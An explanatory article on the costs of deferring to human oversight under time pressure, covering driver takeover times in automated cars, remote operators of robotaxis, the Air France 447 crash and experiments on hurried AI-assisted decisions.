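# When deferring to human oversight is costly or dangerous under time pressure

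## Why asking a human can fail when time is short

Automated systems often pass some decisions to a person instead of making them themselves. This is called deferral. A driverless taxi that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones sends a question to a human operator, and a program that reads medical scans passes the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Deferral is appealing as a safety measure because people still make sense of many situations that machines misread. But it takes time, and it works only if the person answers soon enough and well enough, and if nothing serious goes wrong during the wait. In an urgent case, any of these conditions can fail.

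### One request, step by step

A car drives itself slowly along a jammed freeway while the person in the driver's seat watches a video. There is a crash ahead, and the software cannot find a way around a crash scene. This example comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of the vocabulary of automated driving, though the video is a realistic addition. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) places the several steps that follow on a single timeline.

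The software first has to detect that it can't handle the scene ahead. It then sends a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control, and starts to slow the car. The driver notices the signal, looks up, and has to work out what is on the road and where it is heading. Only then can she choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. Her hands may reach the wheel early, almost by reflex, so Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to her first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 percent. If the car gives no request, the measurement starts at the critical event itself.

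Against this runs the time budget, the time between the request and the moment after which an answer is too late. The difference between them has a name too:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Suppose the request comes eight seconds before the last moment at which braking would still help. A driver who needs five seconds to respond has three to spare, but one who is absorbed in the video and needs ten will be two seconds too late, however sensibly she then steers. If the software takes two seconds longer to recognize the crash scene, the available time falls to six seconds, while the driver still needs just as long to respond.

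When nobody is in the driver's seat, a request for help goes to a remote operator, which adds two delays. Images have to reach the operator, and the reply has to travel back to a vehicle whose surroundings may have changed. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long this takes. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, said the average time from request to advice was "a matter of seconds", and the median one-way signal time was about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for its centers abroad. The network round trip therefore takes about half a second or less, and the rest of the time is spent by a person looking at the scene and choosing a reply.

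*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office drew from the replies, concentrates on the milliseconds of transmission delay. It warns that advice can be out of date when it arrives, and points out that no federal standard sets a maximum transmission delay for this kind of help. The worry about outdated advice is sound, but it applies more strongly to the seconds the operator spends thinking. An average in seconds also doesn't show how long the slowest answers take, and Waymo gave no number for those.

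### Who has to answer

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here because they differ in who or what must respond.

At level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in unprompted, so there may be no takeover request. At level 3 the software does all the driving within set conditions, and the driver may look away as long as she responds to a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in the standard). The software must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, and the definition guarantees no more specific amount of time. Some level 3 cars can also pull over on their own if the shoulder is free, but the driver cannot count on this.

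If a level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it must bring itself, without a driver's help, to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state such as parked on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. That stop is its fallback, meaning what a system does if no answer comes in time. (SAE International also counts a driver's taking over as fallback.) People can still help through remote assistance, in which someone at a distance advises the vehicle while it controls its own driving. Aurora told the senator that if, for any reason, no specialist responds to a truck's request, the truck should perform a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

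On paper, then, silence from the office cannot cause a crash at level 4. The stopped vehicle can still be in somebody's way.

### Late answers, hurried answers and harmful waits

Asking a human fails most plainly when the answer comes too late, because the person's judgment, good or bad, then has no effect on the outcome. How often this happens to drivers depends on how long they need to take over control from the car. Average takeover times range from under a second to almost twenty seconds across studies.

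A person can answer in time and still be wrong because they hurried. Liang and colleagues describe "rush control", in which drivers run out of time before they understand the scene and respond anyway. The studies they review find that tight time budgets produce both short takeover times and poor driving. A positive buffer therefore shows only that the answer came in time. Judging a design by speed alone can mislead, because the drivers who respond fastest may have swerved before looking.

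People also give wrong answers without any visible deadline. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US safety investigators, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote operator a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The operator replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The case is evidence that remote operators can be wrong and that a car may act on their answers, but not yet that haste causes such errors, because nobody has established that the operator rushed.

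The third failure is the harm done by waiting for an answer, whatever the answer turns out to be. Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in downtown Austin. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the scene from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. He took about another 30 seconds to get into the car. Switching off the automated driving and moving the car to a parking garage took nearly a minute more. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

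Hardly any of that time went to deciding what to do. Everyone in the street could see that the car had to move, and one bystander said so. The delay came from trying to reach someone with the power to move it, so a wiser or faster adviser at the far end would have saved little time.

The ambulance took another route, and local emergency officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the blockage did not significantly hinder the response. According to The Austin Chronicle, city officials later described a second blockage nearby, where four or five Waymos stood at an intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on. The cars moved after responders contacted remote assistance. Nobody has shown that a patient was harmed on either street, but the delays show how waiting can hurt people. In July, the US road safety regulator,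 NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

### Harm that grows and harm that falls due

A blocked ambulance and an approaching collision are both urgent, but delay causes harm differently in each. When an ambulance is blocked, the harm grows steadily, so every minute saved helps. Waiting to respond to an approaching collision does no harm until a certain moment, after which the damage is done and further waiting makes no difference.

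*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of software agents that share one busy human, models steady harm by giving each task a "delay weight", a penalty added for every period the task remains unfinished. A task with a weight of 2 that waits five periods accumulates a penalty of 10. The model adds separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time the person spends answering, so a question that the agent withdraws before anyone reads it still incurs a penalty. The paper's example of an urgent task is a decision about a supplier that holds up a purchase, but the same arithmetic applies to a medical emergency.

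If missing the deadline causes a loss L, the expected loss from waiting is L multiplied by the probability that the answer takes longer than the time budget. If the harm is steady, the expected loss is the delay weight multiplied by the average wait.

Average response time and the chance of missing a deadline can rank the same people in opposite order. Suppose one operator always takes six seconds, while another takes two seconds nine times in ten and twenty seconds the tenth time. The second operator averages 3.8 seconds, so she is the better choice when harm grows steadily. With an eight-second deadline, however, she is late one time in ten and the first operator never is. Drivers resemble the second operator, since Liang and colleagues note that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If a company reports only its average response time, readers can estimate steadily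 growing harm but not how often its operators would miss a deadline.

Real emergencies mix gradual harm with deadlines. As ambulances joined the queue in Austin, each minute of delay held up more crews than the last, so the harm grew faster over time. For a bleeding patient, a delay that seems to do gradual harm may include a deadline that nobody at the scene can see.

### Why asking remains a sensible default

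"When unsure, stop and ask" is still the industry's normal rule, for good reasons. A best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes vehicles that go to a minimal risk condition and can request remote assistance when circumstances exceed their design (AVSC, 2023). Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a similar routine to Senator Markey, in which the car comes to a safe stop and then sends its question with a proposed plan.

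The main reason to ask a human is that a person can catch errors the system cannot detect. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras and recognizes an empty bag. The software could only have rechecked its conclusion with the same sensors and model that produced the mistake. People also make mistakes, but different ones. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through" novel situations, which is where machine learning does worst.

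This protection works only if the car asks for help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman worries about a car that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". That risk is a reason to set a low threshold, so that the car calls a person even when the software is only slightly uncertain. Waymo says its cars send questions even in some ambiguous situations where the software could confidently proceed.

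The other reason is that most decisions can wait. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues for systems in which people and AI agents work together, concedes that a human in the loop can be a bottleneck in time-critical work. But it argues that for many complex tasks, a slight delay is acceptable if it makes success much more likely. The paper doesn't measure this, but it fits ordinary office work, where an hour's wait for a signature rarely hurts anyone. Asking can also cause very little delay. Waymo says that in the "vast majority" of cases, the car resolves its question before the operator has answered. A pause can also usually be undone later, which is often not true of a collision or a deleted archive.

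Koopman goes further and says that frequent calls for remote assistance might be an economic problem for a company but not a safety problem. That holds only if the vehicle waits somewhere harmless. The definition of a minimal risk condition concerns the risk of a crash, and SAE International allows a vehicle to reach it by stopping in its own travel lane. A car can therefore meet the definition while blocking an ambulance. Whether stopping to ask is safe depends on what is happening around the system, and the system may understand that no better than whatever it stopped to ask about.

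Designers of systems for urgent cases first need to measure how long people take to respond and how good their answers are when they hurry. These measurements help determine whether an answer is worth the delay. Engineers can also train the system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's. This is called learning to defer, and clinical systems that pass cases to doctors offer a test of it. Designers then have to decide what the system does while it waits, and whether it can send a pre-emptive query, a question put to a person before the decision is due. Some actions may warrant standing authority, which is permission people give in advance so that the system need not ask at the time. There also have to be enough staff for the busiest hour, when an event like San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 can swell the backlog of unanswered requests. Designers of AI agents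 that ask their users for permission face all of these tasks too.

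## How long drivers take to resume control

In experiments, drivers take just under three seconds on average to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. A designer might allow eight or ten seconds, but some drivers take several times as long as the average. Takeover time also ends at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, when she may not yet know what is behind her. Nearly all the figures come from driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

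### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The 129 experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The extremes depend a lot on what the experimenters asked participants to do. In one experiment with a mean of 0.87 seconds, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest experiment, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had little reason to hurry.

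Experiments differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes a response fast or slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment and averaged the differences.

| Difference between the conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
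| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible or vibrating request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they are rougher than the others.

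Holding a device slows drivers much more than looking at a screen does. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the request, which may explain the difference. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover might be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer.

Practice makes the overall average too short to represent drivers who rarely have to take over. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the 520 means include responses from people who had just practiced. A driver who has to take over only twice a year is always nearly as unpracticed as she was the first time.

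Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times mostly reflect how soon drivers see a reason to act, and that cautious older drivers may take over quickly even when they don't have to.

### Why urgency produces fast responses

Mean takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent or the experimenters demanded the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds when there was no urgency. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that people can get ready in about two seconds if they must.

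Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how quickly a driver can act and how quickly she is motivated to act, a distinction they take from older research on braking. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seating position before she takes over, but she skips these steps if she is about to hit something. She takes over faster because she has prepared less, so tight time budgets can lead to rushed control.

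Average takeover times also make drivers look faster than they are in urgent conditions, where slowness matters most, because the slowest drivers are left out. If the simulated car hits an obstacle after four seconds, researchers can't record a takeover time of five seconds, and a participant who never reacts has no takeover time to include in the mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the mean too low, but published averages don't show by how much.

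Drivers also don't use all the extra time a designer gives them. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues list in their review, participants had time budgets of 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Mean takeover time was only about one second longer with the 15-second budget than with the 3-second one. Longer takeover times are therefore a poor argument against longer budgets, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low mean takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

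### Are seven seconds enough?

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to resume control, a convention from a 2013 study of distracted drivers by Gold and colleagues. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles for a July 2025 preprint, found several reasons to doubt this convention. Gold's team noted that drivers given seven seconds had low awareness of the situation. Eriksson and Stanton, who ran their own takeover experiments, reported that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Among the reviewed studies that recommend a fixed time budget, the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

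These studies disagree partly because they use different criteria. One found 10 seconds acceptable for a takeover that was efficient as well as safe. Another asked elderly people about their experience and found they preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. In one experiment, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended budgets left a mean takeover buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This is weak evidence for an optimum, because most of the studies tried only a few budgets and most recommended the longest they had tried or a longer one. The average buffer may therefore reflect the limits of the budgets tested as much as the time drivers need.

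In the journal version of June 2026, Liang and colleagues propose replacing any fixed time budget with one the car sets by predicting how long its driver will need and adding a buffer. A driver absorbed in a game would then get the request to take over earlier than one already watching the road. They expect results to improve as the budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, and to get worse once it is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They have not yet quantified this pattern, but an experiment in their preprint compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met a preset limit on collisions.

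A good prediction doesn't help if the car detects the problem too late. At 120 km/h it travels 233 meters in 7 seconds and 500 meters in 15, so it would have to detect a blocked lane 500 meters away to give its driver the longest recommended time to take over.

### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

If a car allowed only the mean takeover time, a large share of drivers would respond too late, the slowest by a wide margin. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulator trials by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The two engineers urge designers to consider this range as well as the average.

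The published mean and standard deviation (how widely times spread around the mean) are enough to estimate roughly how many drivers would be late. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which older drivers were reading in light traffic when a non-urgent takeover request came. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

To get from these two numbers to the slow end, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. The lognormal is a reasonable choice for response times. It means that the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, so that no time falls below zero and the slow side has a long tail. With mean m and standard deviation s, its two parameters are:

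σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 1.84²/4.33²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.383

A percentile is then exp(μ + zσ), where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile (about 7.8 seconds) and 2.326 for the 99th (about 10.3 seconds). The same formulas can be used to calculate the share of these drivers who would not have responded within a given time.

| Time allowed | Estimated share of drivers not yet responding |
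|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 42% |
| 5 s | 29% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |
| 15 s | 0.06% |

Seven seconds is well above the older group's mean, but about one driver in twelve in that group would still take longer to resume control. For the younger drivers who were reading in the same experiment, the estimate is about one in twenty. They averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Their 99th percentile is 9.6 seconds, not much shorter than the older group's.

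Many experiments also count the time budget up to the collision itself, when it is far too late to start braking. A car traveling at 120 km/h needs about 69 meters to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared. At 120 km/h, it covers that distance in about two seconds. A driver seven seconds from a stationary obstacle therefore has only about five seconds to begin braking, and according to the table, 29 percent of the older readers would not have begun by then.

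These percentages are estimates and could be wrong in either direction. The readers had no reason to hurry, so many of them would probably have responded sooner in an emergency, but the mean leaves out anyone who never responded. The assumed tail doesn't look exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 percent above the median in 14 experiments that reported both, compared with only 9 percent in the lognormal distribution used here. Still, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a 99th percentile of 8.6 seconds instead of 10.3. The choice of distribution matters most at the slow end, where an experiment with a few dozen people has almost no data.

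Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make drivers' times vary more, so the mean is some guide to how slow the slowest drivers will be. Across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, means and standard deviations had a correlation of 0.82. A designer who adds the same two-second margin to every mean would protect drivers least in the conditions that slow them most. But crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't show how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe.

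### From first input to safe driving

A driver can press the brake before she understands the traffic around her. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of resuming control separately. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 took part in a motionless simulator that showed a German freeway. Some drove manually. The others watched the road, read on a tablet or played Tetris while the car drove at 120 km/h. The researchers chose Tetris because it is hard to put down.

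After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to look at a mirror and the speedometer, so some must have been driving before they had checked what was behind them.

The 12 to 15 seconds overstate the delay caused by automation, because people who were already driving manually also took time to check their mirrors. The distracted drivers were up to 5 seconds slower than they were. The manual drivers also had collisions and critical situations about as often, and the strongly distracted drivers went somewhat slower after taking over, as if to compensate. Kuehn and colleagues conclude that the takeover period must be longer than eight seconds if at least 90 percent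 of drivers are to react correctly. Even ten seconds was too short for some participants, and the simulated car had to stop by itself.

A driver can glance in the mirror without understanding what she sees. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested understanding more directly. They showed 34 people aged 20 to 31 animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and indicated whether each was moving faster or slower than their own.

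Participants placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, but improved little after about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The slow improvement in speed judgments matters most when a driver has to change lanes, because she needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching. If she only has to brake for a stopped truck, she doesn't need to know where six vehicles are.

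The experiment was harder than driving because participants had to remember a whole scene and redraw it from above. But it was also easier, because they were young, had nothing to do except watch, and didn't have to put down a tablet or find the pedals.

Steering takes longer to settle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analyzed data from 37 experienced drivers in a motion-based driving simulator. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both, the drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds, then exaggerated corrections for another 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds.

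During those first ten seconds the cars hardly wandered in their lanes, although the drivers had barely begun to steer. Anyone checking only lane position just after the handover might have wrongly concluded that the drivers were in full control. The drivers whose automation switched off because they had looked away also had more erratic eye movements for up to 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues suggest that 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time", a phrase from the US regulator's definition of level 3 at the time. But the figure is hard to use as a time budget, because they measured it from the moment the automation switched off, and drivers can only steady their steering once they have control. An earlier request would give them time to look around, but some of the unsteadiness would probably remain. The experiment also didn't show that everyone was unsafe for 40 seconds,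 since it measured steadiness and attention, and the road had only gentle bends.

### Drivers who have been asleep

Some drivers have fallen asleep while using automated driving systems that require them to watch the road. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied what happens when a takeover request wakes a driver. They asked 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a simulator during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. When the request came, the backrest rose and the driver had 30 seconds to take over. Scalp electrodes measured how deeply each driver had been sleeping.

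People who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took over more slowly than when they had been awake. After deeper sleep, the delay was not statistically significant, but the experiment had too few participants to show that deeper sleep leaves takeover time unchanged. Drivers who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors, so judging by takeover time alone might have identified the wrong group as the most impaired.

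After the drivers were woken from deeper sleep, their brain activity still had the slow rhythms of sleep while their hearts beat faster, perhaps from stress. They took over on an empty, straight road, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have coped with traffic. Tomzig and colleagues advise against waking people from deeper sleep to take over driving, and say that anyone woken that way needs time first, though they don't say how much. Aviation guidelines they cite recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, and few road hazards can be predicted that far ahead.

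### What happens on real roads

The largest of the road studies covers drivers who were supposed to be watching throughout. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of level 2 cars from 364 drivers and examined 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another. The drivers took over on their own initiative, so there was no request from which to measure takeover time, but the recordings show what happened after each takeover.

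In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

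The finding shows that danger often continues to grow after a driver has responded, but it doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. Time to collision keeps falling until the car brakes hard enough to reverse the trend, whoever is driving, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if it had stayed on. Most drivers who braked or steered had started just before the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou see the continued rise in danger as a reason to examine whether automatic braking support is needed throughout the handover, and Kuehn and colleagues also want such assistance to remain available after the driver takes over.

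Road tests can also measure how much warning a real car gives, whereas in a simulator the experimenter chooses the time budget. Kuehn and colleagues assumed that the automation would recognize all its limits in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two cars in situations that made them leave their lanes. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The fastest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who relied on these requests would almost certainly have taken over too late.

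### What simulators cannot show

Researchers rely on simulators because they can't ethically stage near-crashes on public roads. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even when the number of seconds is wrong. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that drivers holding a phone take longer to resume control, but less safe to design a system around a delay of exactly 1.33 seconds.

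It isn't clear whether simulators make drivers look too slow or too fast. Participants know they can't be hurt, so they have less reason to hurry, which would lengthen takeover times. But they also expect something to happen and have usually had a practice drive, which would shorten takeover times. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simpler experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Zhang and colleagues, who accounted for several conditions at once, found that the simulator's realism had no significant effect. Both results could be right if the lack of distraction explains the fast responses more than the basic equipment does.

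Real-world data don't yet show how long drivers typically take to resume control. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average from the mostly simulated experiments. But such takeovers tend to come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and be ready, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading for an hour would respond.

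After months of uneventful commuting, a driver may stop expecting requests at all, and no simulator session can reproduce those months. The road studies described here don't fill this gap, because none of them timed ordinary drivers responding to a genuine level 3 request. Carmakers could fill it by recording every request and response, including requests that nobody answered. Zhang and colleagues already ask researchers to publish the time of each takeover along with the mean, so that others can see how long the slowest drivers took.

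## How good a hurried human answer is

On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to NTSB's preliminary account, three other cars passed the bus before the Waymo sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth passed before the operator, in Novi, Michigan, wrongly replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

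The Waymo was obeying the law until it received the wrong answer from the person whose job was to prevent such mistakes. It might have driven on even without that answer, since Waymo had issued a recall a month earlier over a defect that could make its cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping.

This car didn't reject the operator's advice, though Waymo says its cars can. That safeguard is weak when a car needs an operator to tell it whether a bus's signals are on, because its own evidence is inconclusive and gives it little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. By contrast, a car can reject advice to drive forward if its sensors show a pedestrian in the way.

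The preliminary account doesn't include how long the operator took or what images were on the screen, so the cause of the error is still unknown. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The incidents have continued, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one from March 25, also in Austin. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on November 9 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall's software update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Even a car with better software could pass a school bus if an operator gives it the wrong answer.

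### Why someone brought in late decides worse

A person watching the street would have seen the bus slow down, its lights start to flash and its arms swing out. An operator who joins after the car has stopped must work out what is happening from whatever the cameras show at that moment.

The question can also be too narrow. The Austin operator had to judge whether the signals were active, not whether the car should pass. Someone who can't make out the lights may still notice children at the curb, but has no obvious way to mention them when answering a yes-or-no question about signals.

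A hurried person is more likely to accept an answer the machine suggests. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first figure or opinion they meet and adjust away from it with effort, and they stop adjusting sooner when time is short. Excessive trust in a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. The question in Austin proposed no answer, so neither tendency may have played a part there. They matter more for a company like Motional, whose cars send a proposed plan with the question.

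Lack of practice makes all of this worse. As an automated system improves, people less often have to handle situations it can't, and those situations become more unusual.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at night and in cloud, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report of July 2012.

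| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

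When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots took over an aircraft in level flight that needed only gentle handling. But the autopilot had been countering turbulence, and within two seconds the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right. The flight controls had also switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

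The copilot at the controls responded immediately, so he would have done extremely well if takeover time were the only measure. But he moved the stick almost fully left and right to level the wings, and also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. BEA calls his movements abrupt and excessive, and attributes them to surprise and to crews' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

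The pilots could see and hear that the autopilot had disconnected, but they could not tell why. The screen that lists faults showed several messages, none of which indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to fear flying too fast. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but neither copilot called for it. They had practiced the failure in a simulator months earlier, but the screen had shown no such messages in that exercise.

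The other copilot read the messages aloud before the aircraft was stable, although crews are supposed to stabilize the flight path before looking for the cause. He noticed the climb and told the flying copilot to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough. About 44 seconds after the disconnection, the roll was under control and the wings were still meeting the air at a safe angle. Two seconds later, the stall warning began again. The flying copilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up, which deepened the stall.

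The crew had more than three and a half minutes left and never recognized the stall. By the time the captain came in, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, so he lost the clearest clue to what was wrong. When the copilot who was flying later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.

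We can't tell from one accident how often hurried people make such errors. But BEA reviewed other flights that had lost their speed readings. It found that crews never carried out the emergency maneuver, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This crew also had general experience, since the copilot who was monitoring had 4,479 hours on the type.

The accident is also an unusual kind of deferral, because the autopilot disconnected without prompting for a decision. Answering yes or no is an easier task for an operator, and experiments can measure how well people do it under time pressure.

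### Accuracy against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, recruited 316 people online to act as doctors for sick aliens. Participants had to deduce the best medicine for each alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. The best choice scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Everyone worked for 20 minutes, but some participants saw a timer with a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per patient.

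Some participants had no help, while others saw an AI recommendation, either with the puzzle or only after giving a first answer of their own. The researchers set the AI to average 0.70 and counted how often people matched its recommendation when it was wrong or second-best.

| Help from the AI | Score without / with timer | Seconds per puzzle without / with timer | Poor recommendations accepted without / with timer |
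|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | n/a |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

Without help, people scored about a quarter lower when hurried. When they could see the AI's recommendation, they scored almost as well as they did without the timer, because the AI was usually right, but they accepted many more of its poor recommendations. The timer therefore did a lot of harm to their ability to catch the AI's errors, which is the purpose of a safety check, even though their scores barely fell.

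Asking people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's recommendation reduced this problem but added 14 seconds per puzzle. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants, it seemed to help most those who tended to accept the AI's errors. They scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70 percent when they saw it after answering. People's tendency to accept errors was fairly stable, so an employer could identify during training who needs to answer first.

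Unlike the puzzles about aliens, the task in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) required professional knowledge. The 28 participants were pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

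Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The countdown also made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

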